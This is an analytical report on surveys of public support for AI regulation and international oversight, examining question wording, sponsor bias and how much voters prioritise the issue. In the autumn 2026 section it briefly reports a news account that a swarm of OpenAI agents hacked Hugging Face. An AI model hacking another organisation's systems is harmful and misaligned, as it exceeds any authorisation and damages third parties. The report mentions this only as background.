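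The task described may also have affected people's answers. "Leading" global governance sounds like a contest between countries, where people tend to back their own side. "Operating" an AI system sounds more like a technical job, for which a mixed team may seem safer.

Ratings from the Pew Research Center fit this explanation. In late March 2025, 44% of Americans trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, 43% trusted the EU and 13% trusted China. As in Li's comparison, the United States ranked above China, here by a wide margin. But the one-point gap between the United States and the EU is too small to mean much, so distrust of the rival is a stronger part of the pattern than preference for one's own government, at least in the United States.

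Li found that people who thought AI was good for society and who supported international cooperation trusted all the actors more, even the rival government. Generally trusting people may hold all of these views at once, so this does not prove that telling people about the benefits of AI would make them trust China.

### Whom people trust in 25 countries

Poushter and colleagues ran a much larger survey that covered the United States and 24 other countries, but not China. Between January and April 2025, they interviewed 28,333 adults in the 24 other countries, by phone or face to face in all of them except Australia. The face-to-face interviews in countries such as India, Kenya and Nigeria could include people who are not online, whom internet panels miss.

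Respondents said how much they trusted their own country, the EU, the United States and China to regulate the use of AI effectively. The table gives the share with "a lot of" or "some" trust. The median is the middle value when the 25 countries are ranked, so each country counts equally, whatever its population.

| Respondents in | Own country | EU | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 44% | 43% | 44% | 13% |
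| Germany | 70% | 71% | 33% | 23% |
| France | 47% | 47% | 21% | 17% |
| United Kingdom | 57% | 56% | 37% | 24% |
| Greece | 22% | 38% | 37% | 34% |
| Japan | 41% | 43% | 41% | 7% |
| South Korea | 55% | 53% | 58% | 21% |
| India | 89% | 44% | 64% | 27% |
| Indonesia | 74% | 58% | 54% | 64% |
| Kenya | 54% | 58% | 62% | 61% |
| Nigeria | 46% | 72% | 79% | 79% |
| South Africa | 64% | 42% | 50% | 57% |
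| Brazil | 36% | 26% | 35% | 32% |
| Median of all 25 countries | 55% | 53% | 37% | 27% |

People trusted the EU almost as much as their own countries. The median share who trusted it was 54% in the nine member states surveyed and 48% elsewhere, so its members only partly explain the result. But no power had the trust of a majority in every country. In Brazil, only 26% trusted the EU. Nigerians trusted China and the United States equally, and both far more than their own country.

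Li's two publics trusted their own country most, but in nine of the 25 countries more people trusted at least one of the outside powers, though in Germany and Japan the difference was only a point or two. In Greece, more people trusted each of the three outside powers than trusted the Greek state. Publics like these might welcome an international regulator because they expect little from their national one.

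People's trust in a country to regulate AI partly reflects whether they like that country. In Turkey, 57% of those with a favourable view of the United States trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 12% of those with an unfavourable view. Opinions of a country can change with a new president or a war, so the early 2025 figures may already be out of date, especially for the United States.

It is also unclear what respondents thought the foreign power would be regulating. An Indonesian who trusts China on AI may believe that Beijing controls its own companies well, but still not want Chinese officials to write the rules for Indonesia. Trust in a regulator is therefore only a rough guide to whether people would accept it as the sponsor of an international body.

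### Which sponsor could keep both publics

An AI agency with inspection powers would need the United States and China above all, because most AI systems come from these two countries, but neither could easily sponsor it alone. NTU's *US-China's tussle over AI standards is a battle for trust* (2025) reports that China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation in July 2025, probably to be based in Shanghai. Many people in Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa could trust such a body from the start. But 76% of Americans and 73% of Japanese distrust China as a regulator of AI.

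An American-led body would have the opposite problem. The Chinese respondents in Li's survey trusted the United States least, and only a third of Germans and a fifth of French people trusted it to regulate AI. Even among Americans, 47% did not trust their own country to regulate it.

The EU would meet less resistance. Slightly more Americans trust it than don't (43% to 40%), and Chinese respondents' trust in it fell between their trust in their own government and in the American one. But an EU-led body would start with weak support in Latin America, and some Europeans would object too. In Germany, 78% of people with an unfavourable view of the right-wing populist AfD trusted the EU on AI, compared with 43% of those who liked the party.

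The United Nations has the advantage that the United States and China are already members. Across six countries, including these two, people preferred the UN to lead the drafting of an international AI agreement. Devex's *Public backs global cooperation as trust in institutions falters* reports a Rockefeller Foundation poll of more than 35,000 adults in 33 countries, again including both, in which 58% said they trusted the UN. The poll measured general trust in the UN, not trust in it on AI, and trust could be much lower than 58% in one of the two countries.

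Governments may be a bigger obstacle to a UN body than the public. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* recounts that at the UN Security Council in September 2025, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI, while China endorsed multilateral oversight. If only China's government backed a UN agency, many Americans might see it as a Chinese project, and it would lose the advantage of neutrality.

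The safest sponsor of international oversight would probably be the UN or another broad group of states, with the American and Chinese governments as founding members and neither in charge. Each public would then see the government it trusts most among the founders, but also the one it trusts least. In the 47-country study by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, at least 60% of people in every country, including the US and China, agreed that international law should regulate AI.

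Researchers could also have a visible role in such a body. In the same study, people had more confidence in their own country's universities and research institutions to use AI in the public interest than in their government. They might therefore accept a mixed team of American, Chinese and other scientists as inspectors more readily than officials from any one government. But none of these surveys described a jointly run agency to Americans and Chinese, so nobody knows whether their own government's involvement would reassure people more than the rival's would put them off.

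## How question wording and comparisons with other industries change the answers

In a June 2026 survey, 63% of American likely voters chose a temporary ban on building more powerful AI when the alternative was no regulation, but only 21% chose it when the alternative was mandatory safety standards. Support for an AI policy, whether a ban or an international agency, can depend heavily on which alternative the pollster offers.

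### One ban, two results

The figures come from the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a report on 1,007 people from opt-in panels who answered on 10 and 11 June. Its margin of error is 4.2 points, which makes it about as precise as a random sample of 540. The full questionnaire, the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), describes three policies:

- **No regulation:** AI systems face no requirements, and users bear all responsibility for illegal activity.
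- **Guardrails:** companies must build safety and security measures into their most advanced models, including protections against helping to create bioweapons and against evading human control.
- **Ban:** building systems more powerful than today's is illegal for the time being, until research proves that they would be safe.

Respondents chose between two policies at a time.

| Choice | First policy | Second policy | Not sure |
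|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrails or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Guardrails or ban | 66% | 21% | 13% |
| Ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 19% |

Support for the ban fell from 63% to 21% when guardrails were added as an option. Most of the people who chose the ban over no regulation apparently wanted some kind of rule, and the ban was the only one offered.

The institute found a smaller shift on data centres. When the alternative was a data centre with no AI-specific rules, 57% would keep new ones out of their community. This fell to 38% when the alternative included guardrails.

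The ranking of the three AI policies was more stable than the percentages supporting each one. Democrats, Republicans and independents all ranked guardrails first, a ban second and no regulation third. The parties differed more on data centres, where 44% of Democrats preferred a local ban and 44% preferred guardrails.

The institute also counts eight questions on federal oversight of advanced AI, with support ranging from 59% to 78%. Support was lowest for government tests of national security risks, with 59% in favor and 23% opposed. Respondents to that question had first read that such tests could slow American AI development and give the government too much influence over private companies.

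### What the published questionnaire reveals

The AI Policy Institute's claim that its forced choices set each option against its strongest objection is only partly true. The guardrails option mentions bioweapons and loss of human control but no costs, and the no-regulation option mentions no benefits, such as faster innovation. The 78% who chose guardrails therefore preferred rules with attractive aims to an absence of rules with no stated advantage. Support was between 59% and 71% on the oversight questions that did include an objection, which is a better estimate of how much support remains after people hear a counterargument.

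Three other questions gave no counter-argument. In one, respondents agreed or disagreed that there is a serious risk of losing control of AI and that Congress should ensure it is addressed. The wording presents the risk as a fact and combines two claims, so the 84% who agreed may have been agreeing with either one. In another, 86% agreed that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed "off switch", but it is hard to see why anyone would object to one that had no drawbacks.

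The AI Policy Institute has a stake in the answers. Its donation page, *Help us Advocate for Regulating AI*, states the institute's mission as reducing extreme risks from AI "through targeted regulation of the AI industry", which is close to the guardrails option that won every comparison. The institute says its founder, Daniel Colson, also runs a separate lobbying organisation, the AI Policy Network. This does not make the result wrong, but the institute had a reason to describe the guardrails option attractively.

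Because the institute published every question, readers can find such problems themselves and check its claims. According to a heading in the report, every oversight measure tested "clears 65%" among Republicans, but in the questionnaire 61% of them supported government-led safety standards and 49% supported shared international standards.

Publication does not correct any bias from the choice of questions, which the institute wrote and reviewed internally, or from the kind of people who join online panels. It is also unclear whether the same people answered all three pairings. The institute reports that it put some versions of its questions to separate parts of the sample, but it published no subsample sizes for the policy questions. If the same people answered all three, their earlier answers may have affected later ones.

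The institute also had the polling company YouGov repeat some of its questions in 2023, with similar results. This is evidence that the institute's panels are sound, but YouGov used identical wording, so any slant in the questions would have influenced both sets of answers.

### A pause that two-thirds support

The Future of Life Institute, which organised a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems, commissioned a survey of 2,000 US adults in the autumn of 2025. The Institute's report, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), found that 73% supported "slow, heavily regulated" development, 64% supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe, and 12% opposed strong regulation.

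"Slow" and "heavily regulated" are unflattering words, so the wording probably did not inflate the 73%. But "until it is proven safe" makes a pause sound temporary and reasonable, although nobody has agreed what would count as proof, so the pause might never end.

*Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the full report from the polling firm Bryson Gillette, contains the descriptions that respondents read first. These gave supporters and critics about equal space, but the description of superhuman AI added that many researchers think it could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks. Respondents also rated reasons for and against developing such systems, from curing diseases to human extinction. If the questionnaire followed the report's order, they had just considered extinction when they gave their views on regulation.

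Respondents rated each approach separately and could support several. About as many people wanted AI regulated like pharmaceuticals as wanted slow, heavily regulated development. "Regulation like software" came third, ahead of the pause, so at least 64% supported it. At least 37% (73 + 64 − 100) must therefore have supported both the drug model and the software model, even though a new drug needs official approval before it goes on sale and most software does not. Many respondents evidently liked the word "regulation" without having a firm view of what kind they wanted.

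The pause resembles the AI Policy Institute's ban, which would also last until research had shown more powerful systems to be safe. The Future of Life Institute found 64% support for the pause but did not ask respondents to choose between it and strict rules. The ban had 63% support when the alternative was no regulation, but 21% when the alternative was guardrails. Many supporters of the pause would therefore probably settle for strict rules too.

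### An agency like the drug regulator: 55% or 70%

Two polls from 2023 show how much results can differ even when the questions are nearly the same. In late January, Monmouth University (2023) asked Americans whether they would favour or oppose "having a federal agency regulate the use of artificial intelligence" much as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates the approval of drugs and medical devices. In April, the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI in a similar way to the FDA.

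| | Monmouth | Rethink Priorities |
|---|---|---|
| In favour | 55% | 70% |
| Against | 41% | 21% |
| Don't know | 4% | 9% |
| Sample | 805 adults, random | 2,444 adults, opt-in, adjusted with a statistical model |
| Method | Live telephone interviews | Online |

Monmouth's margin of error was 5.7 points, so chance alone is very unlikely to explain the 15-point gap. Monmouth asked about creating an agency, while a yes to Rethink Priorities could simply mean that AI should be regulated. The samples also came from different sources, and between the two polls OpenAI released GPT-4 and the open letter about a pause was in the news.

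Fear of AI does not explain the gap. Monmouth found less demand for regulation even though it defined AI as computers "being able to think for themselves", which Stein-Perlman (2023), in *The public supports regulating AI for safety*, called relatively scary. Its respondents were also much more pessimistic. Only 9% expected AI to do more good than harm, compared with 48% in the Rethink Priorities poll, though the later poll offered more degrees of good and harm as answers.

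Only an experiment that changed one thing at a time could show how much each difference contributed. But if two competent pollsters can get results 15 points apart with almost the same question, a smaller gap between polls by different organisations is weak evidence that opinion has changed.

Rethink Priorities also repeated a YouGov question about the proposed pause, using wording it considered more neutral. Its version said that "some" technology leaders were in favour and others disagreed, whereas one YouGov version had mentioned more than 1,000 in favour. Support was 51%, compared with 58% to 61% in YouGov's three versions. One of those versions also included an opposing view and still got 60%, so the counter-argument alone probably does not explain the difference.

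### Drugs, nuclear treaties and aviation

Pollsters compare AI regulation with drug regulation more often than with anything else. The comparison is easy to understand because most people know that a company needs approval before it can sell a new medicine. But it describes a national regulator that approves products, so public support for this model is not evidence of support for an international body.

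The AI Policy Institute asked likely voters to choose between "light-touch oversight", which relies mostly on companies' own tests, and a formal safety review before release. The introduction mentioned officials who compare such a review to the one for new drugs, and others who fear red tape and slower innovation. The review won 68% to 20%. In a Future of Life Institute poll of February 2026, 74% agreed that chatbots, "like drugs", should undergo safety testing before release (*AI Principles*, 2026). That statement also mentioned suicidal thoughts and worsening mental health, so the result does not isolate the effect of the drug comparison.

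Mentioning drugs may not change the answers much. In the AI Policy Institute survey, 71% supported a bill requiring safety tests before release and 65% preferred mandatory reviews to voluntary ones, though neither question mentioned drugs. The proper test would be to include the comparison for a random subset of respondents, which none of these pollsters did.

Republicans seem to have become more receptive. In Monmouth's poll, 36% of them favoured an FDA-like agency, while 64% chose the drug-style review in 2026. Their views may have shifted over the three years between the polls or with the change of president, because Republicans now have more confidence in the government to regulate AI than they did under Joe Biden. But the later question offered a "review process", which may sound less bureaucratic than a new federal agency.

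Polls on international AI rules usually compare them with rules on nuclear technology. The Maryland researchers, for instance, likened their proposed treaty to earlier ones on nuclear and biochemical weapons. Comparisons with aviation are much rarer, and no published poll appears to use aviation alone. In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute asked about working with other countries on shared safety standards for the most advanced AI, "similar to international agreements on nuclear technology or aviation safety". In that poll, 55% were in favour, 26% were opposed and 19% were not sure.

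That question cannot show whether people prefer the nuclear or the aviation model, because it presents them as interchangeable. The proposal is closer to the aviation model. It mentions shared standards but no international inspections of companies, so supporters of an "IAEA for AI" can't count the 55% as support for inspections.

Respondents had first read arguments for and against shared standards. The argument for them was that AI risks cross borders and that companies could otherwise move to countries with weaker rules. The argument against them was that foreign governments could gain influence over American companies while China carried on without restrictions. Of the eight proposals the institute asked people to support or oppose, this one had the least support and the most opposition. Republicans favoured it by 49% to 33%, and independents by 60% to 16%.

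The 55% in favour in the AI Policy Institute's survey is 22 points below the 77% who favoured working on a treaty in the Maryland surveys, but the Maryland respondents could not answer "not sure". Among the AI Policy Institute's respondents who took a side, 68% were in favour (55 ÷ 81), so the extra answer option may explain more than half of the gap. The objections about China and foreign influence could explain the rest, as could differences between the samples.

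### People who agree, and people who have not thought about it

YouGov names two main concerns in measuring support for policies. The first is that agree/disagree questions encourage acquiescence, the habit of agreeing with almost any statement. The second is that some questions give a reason for only one side. *Acquiescence Bias and Criterion Validity*, an academic study, found that political scientists often overlook acquiescence.

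Sample quality also affects the answers. In *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias*, Cruz, Bouyamourn and Ornstein (2026) repeated an experiment on belief in conspiracy theories and found that acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content, was about a third as common in a better panel. They warned against drawing conclusions from low-quality online surveys.

A simple calculation shows when the problem matters. Suppose a share *a* of respondents agrees with everything, and a share *s* of the others really supports the policy. Then:

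measured support = a + (1 − a) × s

If a is 10%, the 86% for an off switch corresponds to real support of about 84%, and the 55% for shared international standards corresponds to exactly 50%. A small bias can therefore erase a narrow majority while barely changing a large one. The 10% is an invented figure, though, and people may be less inclined to say yes when the options are "support" and "oppose" and they have read both sides.

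Careless answers can also understate support for restrictions. In the Future of Life Institute poll of February 2026, 8% of respondents strongly disagreed that AI companies "should not be allowed" to stunt children's growth. Few of them can have meant it. Some probably misread the "not", and others may not have read the statement at all.

Even people who read a question carefully can make up an opinion on the spot. Rethink Priorities called these "pseudo-opinions" and considered its own results preliminary partly for that reason. The problem was probably worse when AI was less familiar. In April 2017, Morning Consult polled 2,200 Americans, of whom 71% supported national regulation of AI and 67% supported international regulation. But *Poll Shows Strong Support for AI Regulation* (Scherer, 2017) notes that 21% had heard "nothing at all" about AI and 27% "not much".

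In the sample, 67% supported international regulation of AI and 48% had heard little or nothing about AI, so at least 15% (67 + 48 − 100) were in both groups. The overlap would be about 32% if support did not depend on how much people had heard. Only 15% were unsure about national regulation. Even if all of them were among the 48% who had heard little or nothing, about two-thirds of that group (33 of 48 points) still gave an opinion.

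Scherer called the support broad but not especially deep, since just over a third of respondents strongly supported regulation. Scherer thought support could rise or fall quickly, and guessed that people who knew more about AI would want less regulation. But in a later Bryson Gillette survey, respondents who scored high on a short test of what current AI can do were more likely to want strong regulation. Of these high scorers, 71% thought that expert-level AI should never be developed or should wait until it is proven controllable and safe, compared with 45% of low scorers.

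People with low scores were also more open to opposite policies. They favoured heavily regulated development most, but 39% also supported unrestricted development. Uninformed respondents thus add noise to the results, but they do not seem to explain the majority for regulation.

### Why the polls still point the same way

Despite these problems, supporters of regulation consistently outnumber opponents in polls. Among the polls on domestic rules discussed here, the narrowest lead is Monmouth's 55% to 41%. Monmouth is a university with no AI policy to promote, and it used a random sample. In April 2026, about three-quarters of 1,099 US adult citizens told YouGov (2026) that AI should be more regulated, and 4% wanted less regulation. Fox News, which draws its samples at random from voter files, found in 2026 that voters ranked safeguards ahead of innovation.

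In a broader review, *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance*, Dreksler, Clare and colleagues (2025) also found that support for regulation consistently outweighs opposition. They drew on a database of about 1,800 questions from 218 studies, and warn that inconsistent questions make surveys hard to compare.

If neutral pollsters and telephone interviews also find a result, biased sponsors and poor online panels cannot explain it. Agreement between polls does less to rule out errors caused by faults they share. Most polls ask about AI on its own, without asking how much it matters to people compared with other issues, and few mention what rules would cost.

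The same argument is weaker for international rules because the results are less consistent. Dreksler and colleagues report that in July 2023, after reading arguments for each, 41% of US voters preferred international regulation and 24% preferred national regulation. About a third chose neither. For military uses of AI, 60% preferred international rules. In the Fox News poll of May 2026, voters divided almost evenly between coordinating regulation with other countries and acting independently. Americans mostly approve of international cooperation on AI when a pollster proposes it, but whether a majority prefers it to national rules depends on the wording and the kind of AI.

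## The polls of autumn 2026: safety, the race with China and votes

In September 2026 the heads of several AI companies publicly raised the idea of slowing down, and President Trump called the warnings about AI a hoax. Pollsters that month were therefore asking about a live political dispute. Large majorities of Americans still wanted safety rules, but the public was much less sure about letting other countries get ahead. When pollsters asked what Congress should work on, more people chose living costs than AI regulation.

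### From the warnings to the White House accord

The alarm followed several security breaches. In July a swarm of AI agents from OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026). Such incidents led Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, to promise to slow development of the most advanced models and to call for stricter safeguards. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk also raised the idea of a slowdown, according to the Romanian broadcaster Digi24. One Anthropic employee put the chance that AI will destroy humanity at more than 10%.

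Politicians reacted in opposite ways. Ursula von der Leyen, President of the European Commission, joined the calls for a pause and invited the leading AI companies to talks. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, told state agencies to study whether to require an off switch in the most advanced models. Trump's "hoax" remark ended any chance of a quick bipartisan deal in Washington. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia also played down the dangers.

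On 29 September, after a White House lunch, Trump announced that the AI industry had agreed to regulate itself. About 20 executives accepted outside safety assessments of their models and regular meetings on best practice, and promised tighter internal controls, according to Elbalad News' *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*. The measures are voluntary and take the place of new federal rules.

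### Slower, but not stopped

The most detailed poll came out the next day. Quinnipiac University had interviewed 1,202 US adults between 24 and 27 September, just before the accord, with a margin of error of 3.5 points. According to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 91% thought it important for the United States to establish guardrails for AI, including 74% who thought it very important. 86% favoured requiring AI developers to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", while 9% were opposed.

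Most polls on AI rules don't mention a cost, and this one did. But for most respondents a slowdown was hardly a cost, as their answers to another question show. They chose from four views of what US companies should do:

| What AI companies should do | Share |
|---|---|
| Stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated | 30% |
| Slow development down, also for the sake of safety | 47% |
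| Keep the current pace | 14% |
| Speed up | 5% |

A safety standard that delays AI would give the 77% who wanted companies to stop or slow down both the safety and the delay they want. The 86% figure is therefore weak evidence that people would give up something they value for safety.

The question also did not specify who would set the standards. "Independent" could refer to a US agency, an auditor paid by the company, or an international body. In another autumn poll, 74% of voters wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI, according to MediaPost's *Poll: Most US Voters Want Strong AI Regulation* (2026). That agency would also be national, and the word "bipartisan" presents it favorably.

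The White House accord also provides for outside assessments, so some supporters of independent standards might consider it a reasonable start. But it does not require them, and it relies on the leaders of AI companies, whom much of the public distrusts. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 74% had little or no trust in these leaders, including 45% who had none. The poll was conducted before the accord existed, so it included no question about it.

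As in the June poll that offered a ban and guardrails, a minority chose a complete stop when a milder option was available. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a poll published on 18 September, likewise found that Americans want to slow development but not stop it. It also found some optimism about scientific advances, which may be one reason people don't want to abandon the technology.

At almost the same time as Quinnipiac, the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, asked 2,140 adults from a probability panel a slightly different question, about the current speed of AI development. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% considered it too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, while 8% considered it too slow. The 64% is 13 points below the 77% in Quinnipiac's poll who wanted companies to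 slow down or stop. Quinnipiac's options for going slower gave safety as a reason, which may have attracted people who had no complaint about the pace itself. The 64% is therefore probably the better estimate of how many people are unhappy with the pace without being given a reason.

Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reported that about 8 in 10 adults in the same AP-NORC poll called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and that nearly as many wanted the government to protect workers. Respondents rated each goal separately, so they did not have to choose between them.

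### Was it only a panic?

Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the US Abundance Institute, read the September polls as a classic technology panic, with few harms today but much fear of the future. Chilson noted that in five of the six countries in a Politico poll, at least a third of people rarely or never used AI. According to Digi24, Chilson told Politico that these people had heard frightening stories without feeling the benefits, and that their fear would ease as they gained experience with AI.

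Opinion mostly did not worsen during the month of warnings, which counts against that explanation. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. Demand for regulation also predated the warnings. In March 2026, 74% of Americans thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI, up from 69% in April 2025 (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026).

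The differences between age groups do not fit Chilson's explanation very well. Fortune reported that people under 30 were more concerned about the speed of AI than people over 60, although AP-NORC had earlier found that young adults used it most. Chilson may still be right about the most extreme fears, since few people can have any experience of an AI that threatens humanity. But the same lack of experience makes these fears hard to correct through everyday use.

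When asked which concerned them more, 52% of Americans chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. Checking whether developers could shut down their models would address only the less common worry, so an international agency would come closer to addressing what people fear if it also checked safeguards against misuse, such as help with building weapons.

### What people would give up to be safe

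Losing the lead to China would be more serious than a delay, and the Trump administration's main argument against strict rules is that they would let China take the lead. Politico asked people in six countries about falling behind. The polling company Public First interviewed more than 2,000 people in each of Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Spain and the United States between 13 and 15 September, with a margin of error of 2.2 points, according to the Ukrainian news site Irtafax.

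In one question, respondents could say either that AI is already good enough and developers should pause to reduce the risks, or that development should continue because more powerful AI would bring significant benefits. Between 45.1% (in Germany) and 50.8% (in Britain) chose the pause, and between 30.6% and 39.8% chose to continue. The pause led in every country, but only the British figure is above half, and by less than the margin of error. Digi24's claim that majorities in the United States, Canada and Europe want a pause is therefore too strong. The pause option also included the statement that AI is already good enough, so some people may have chosen it because they have no use for better AI.

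Another question asked whether people would accept the risk of their own country falling behind others in technology for the sake of safety. In Canada and Britain, 53% would. Goddard's *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (2026) quotes Politico's finding that Americans were split on whether slowing down and perhaps falling behind was acceptable, even though 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity.

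Trump's voters were the most protective of the US lead. Almost half said the United States should not let other countries get ahead, even if staying in front meant taking risks. They were almost evenly divided on the pause, with 44% for it and 40% for carrying on. They were also more likely than Kamala Harris's voters to dismiss the warnings from AI company staff as marketing, although people in all six countries tended to think the staff were sincere.

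Canadians and Britons who accept falling behind mostly accept the present situation, while Americans who do so give up first place. The American split is therefore better evidence of what people would sacrifice. It also fits the seven-country experiment, where only Americans and Chinese did not prefer international rules. Public First did not survey China, so its results cannot show whether people there would let the United States stay ahead.

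American pollsters have framed the choice between AI safety and the race with China in several ways. In a Fox News poll in December 2025, voters chose between careful and rapid AI development (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). In April 2026, the polling firm Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters about stricter rules that might make the United States lose its lead (Swartz, 2026, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*). A news report from May, *Poll: Job losses, China threats split GOP on Trump's AI agenda* (2026), separated Trump voters who identify with the "Make America Great Again" (MAGA) movement from those who don't. *Trump and AI* (2026), an online poll of 1,007 likely voters on 15 and 16 September, did not mention China.

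| Poll | What respondents weighed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Trump and AI*, September 2026 | Safety or innovation | 76% safety, 12% innovation |
| Balara, December 2025 | A careful approach to manage risks, or rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China | About 8 in 10 careful, 2 in 10 rapid |
| Swartz, April 2026 | Stricter regulation, even if the lead may go to China | Majority for stricter regulation |
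| *Poll*, May 2026 | Safe and well-regulated AI even if China develops faster, or beating China even with fewer safeguards | MAGA Trump voters 42% to 42%, other Trump voters 54% for safety |
| Goddard, September 2026 | Slowing down and perhaps falling behind, or not | Americans split |

Respondents prefer safety by wide margins to "innovation", even among Republicans (73% to 18%), and to "rapid" progress, which sounds reckless next to "careful". Support for safety is lower when respondents are told that a rival would gain, except in the Change Research poll. The polls surveyed different groups at different times, so the table can't show how much of this difference is due to wording. Still, quoting only the 76% leaves out the objection opponents of an AI treaty would raise first, that a rival would gain.

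Many Americans want both AI safety and a lead over China. In Quinnipiac's survey, 81% put safety ahead of leading on innovation and 69% thought it important to stay ahead of China, according to Claims Journal, so at least half (81 + 69 − 100) must have held both views. Quinnipiac did not ask them to rank safety against competition with China specifically. AP-NORC used a stricter standard and found that slightly under half of adults considered competing with China extremely or very important, compared with 8 in 10 for human control.

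### The choice that the pollsters left out

An international agreement is supposed to remove the dilemma in these questions by slowing both countries at once. None of the questions in the table offered that option, so it is risky to treat the answers as evidence of attitudes to a treaty.

Politico's question about whether the United States should accept falling behind China does not distinguish between two kinds of voters who answer no. One would most like both countries to slow down together but would rather race than watch China race alone. The other wants American supremacy whatever the risk. Only the first would support a treaty that also bound China.

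Voters who fear falling behind China need inspections to know that China is keeping a treaty, while those who would accept an American slowdown anyway can live with a treaty that China might break. A strict inspection agency could therefore appeal to some of the people who look most hawkish in the polls, though they may doubt that inspectors would ever catch China cheating.

The closest thing to a test in 2026 is still the contrast between Republicans' support for a treaty in the Maryland survey and their preference for acting independently in the May Fox News poll, but neither question named China as a partner. The age pattern in the May poll is also odd if fear of AI makes people want an agreement. Voters aged 65 and over preferred coordinating with other countries by 54% to 45%, while voters under 30, who belong to the more worried generation, split 49% to 50%. Whether people want AI to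 slow down seems fairly separate from whether they want other countries to help decide how.

A better question would offer three options: the United States slows down alone, both countries slow down under inspection, or neither slows down. Pollsters could then ask people who chose the shared slowdown what they would want if inspectors found China in breach.

### What voters want Congress to do first

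Salience is how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues, for instance when they vote. Pollsters can't measure it by asking about AI alone. The midterm elections on 3 November gave them a reason to ask about priorities.

Reuters and Ipsos surveyed 1,705 adults from KnowledgePanel, a probability panel, between 6 and 9 November, with a margin of error of 2.4 points (Ipsos, 2026). Nine in ten respondents wanted Congress to focus on the cost of living in its first 100 days, according to The Straits Times' *Most Americans want new Democratic Congress to end Trump's Iran war*. Smaller shares chose AI regulation, immigration reform or climate change. The Reuters text gives no figure for AI regulation, so the size of the gap is unclear.

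*Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran* (Sanders and Catalini, 2026) reports an October poll for AP-NORC in which the top priorities came in the same order. About 8 in 10 registered voters wanted lower living costs to be among the next Congress's highest priorities, and about 7 in 10 said the same of ending the war with Iran.

*The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports a September poll in which 1,502 registered voters said which of 13 issues they cared about, and AI came last. The poll was for a new advocacy group launched by Alex Bores, who had lost a race for Congress in New York in which he was a prominent target of the AI industry. The result is fairly believable because the group wanted AI to matter to voters.

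This is hard to reconcile with the 63% of Americans who saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Someone who took that possibility literally might be expected to put it near the top of any list. People may think the danger is far off and worry more about this month's bills. They may also see no point in asking for something nobody can deliver. A truck driver in Minnesota told the Associated Press that losing work to self-driving trucks was the biggest worry, and that an individual could do nothing to control AI, Fortune reported. Or people may tell a pollster that AI could cause extinction without changing anything else they think or do.

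Many people also have no settled view of what their leaders are doing about AI. In *Trump and AI*, 29% of likely voters polled during the September dispute were unsure whether they approved of Trump's AI policy, but only 2% were unsure about his performance as president. Among Republicans, the figures were 42% and 0%.

### A majority without a party

Neither party has become the obvious choice for people who want AI rules. Three polls asked voters or adults to compare the parties:

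| Poll | Question | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times/Siena, published 15 September | Whom voters trust more to handle AI | Slightly behind | Slightly ahead |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | Which party would do a better job handling AI | 23% | 21% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, 6–9 November | Which party has the better approach to regulating AI | 28% | 20% |

The Republican lead in the first poll was the party's only good result in that survey, according to *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026). The three results may not show a swing to the Democrats, because the last question was about regulation, a more Democratic theme than "handling" AI, and the Democrats had just won an election. The people who picked neither party are more important. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% trusted neither party to do a good job, Labow reported. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, about half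 were unsure or thought neither party was better.

A voter who wants AI rules but sees no difference between the parties has no way to vote for them. This is the core of the argument that public demand is broad but weak. The side with fewer supporters can also carry as much weight if its supporters care more. Take Quinnipiac's 86% in favour of independent standards and 9% against. If only 3% of the supporters would switch their vote over the issue, but 30% of the opponents would, then the two sides move almost the same number of votes:

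0.86 × 3% ≈ 2.6% of voters for the standards

0.09 × 30% = 2.7% of voters against them

The 3% and 30% are invented, and nobody has shown that ordinary opponents of AI rules feel so strongly. But companies that face inspections do care, and they can spend on campaigns. According to the May report on Trump voters, super PACs, which can raise unlimited sums for election campaigns, had already formed on both the pro-innovation and pro-regulation sides.

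### Whether the issue is gaining weight

The reply is that AI is becoming more important to voters and that surveys are slow to show it. The best evidence is a Quinnipiac poll from September, in which 72% of Americans said they would oppose a new data centre in their community, up from 65% in March, according to Claims Journal. If the March sample was about as large as September's, chance alone would not normally produce a rise that big. Many candidates from both parties campaigned against the expansion of AI, which suggests they expected this to win votes.

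Lists of issues may also understate AI's importance. Someone who blames a data centre for their electricity bill will probably tick "cost of living", and a worker who fears automation may tick "jobs". That leaves "AI" mainly for concerns about the risks of the technology itself, so it might come last even if AI bothers people in several ways.

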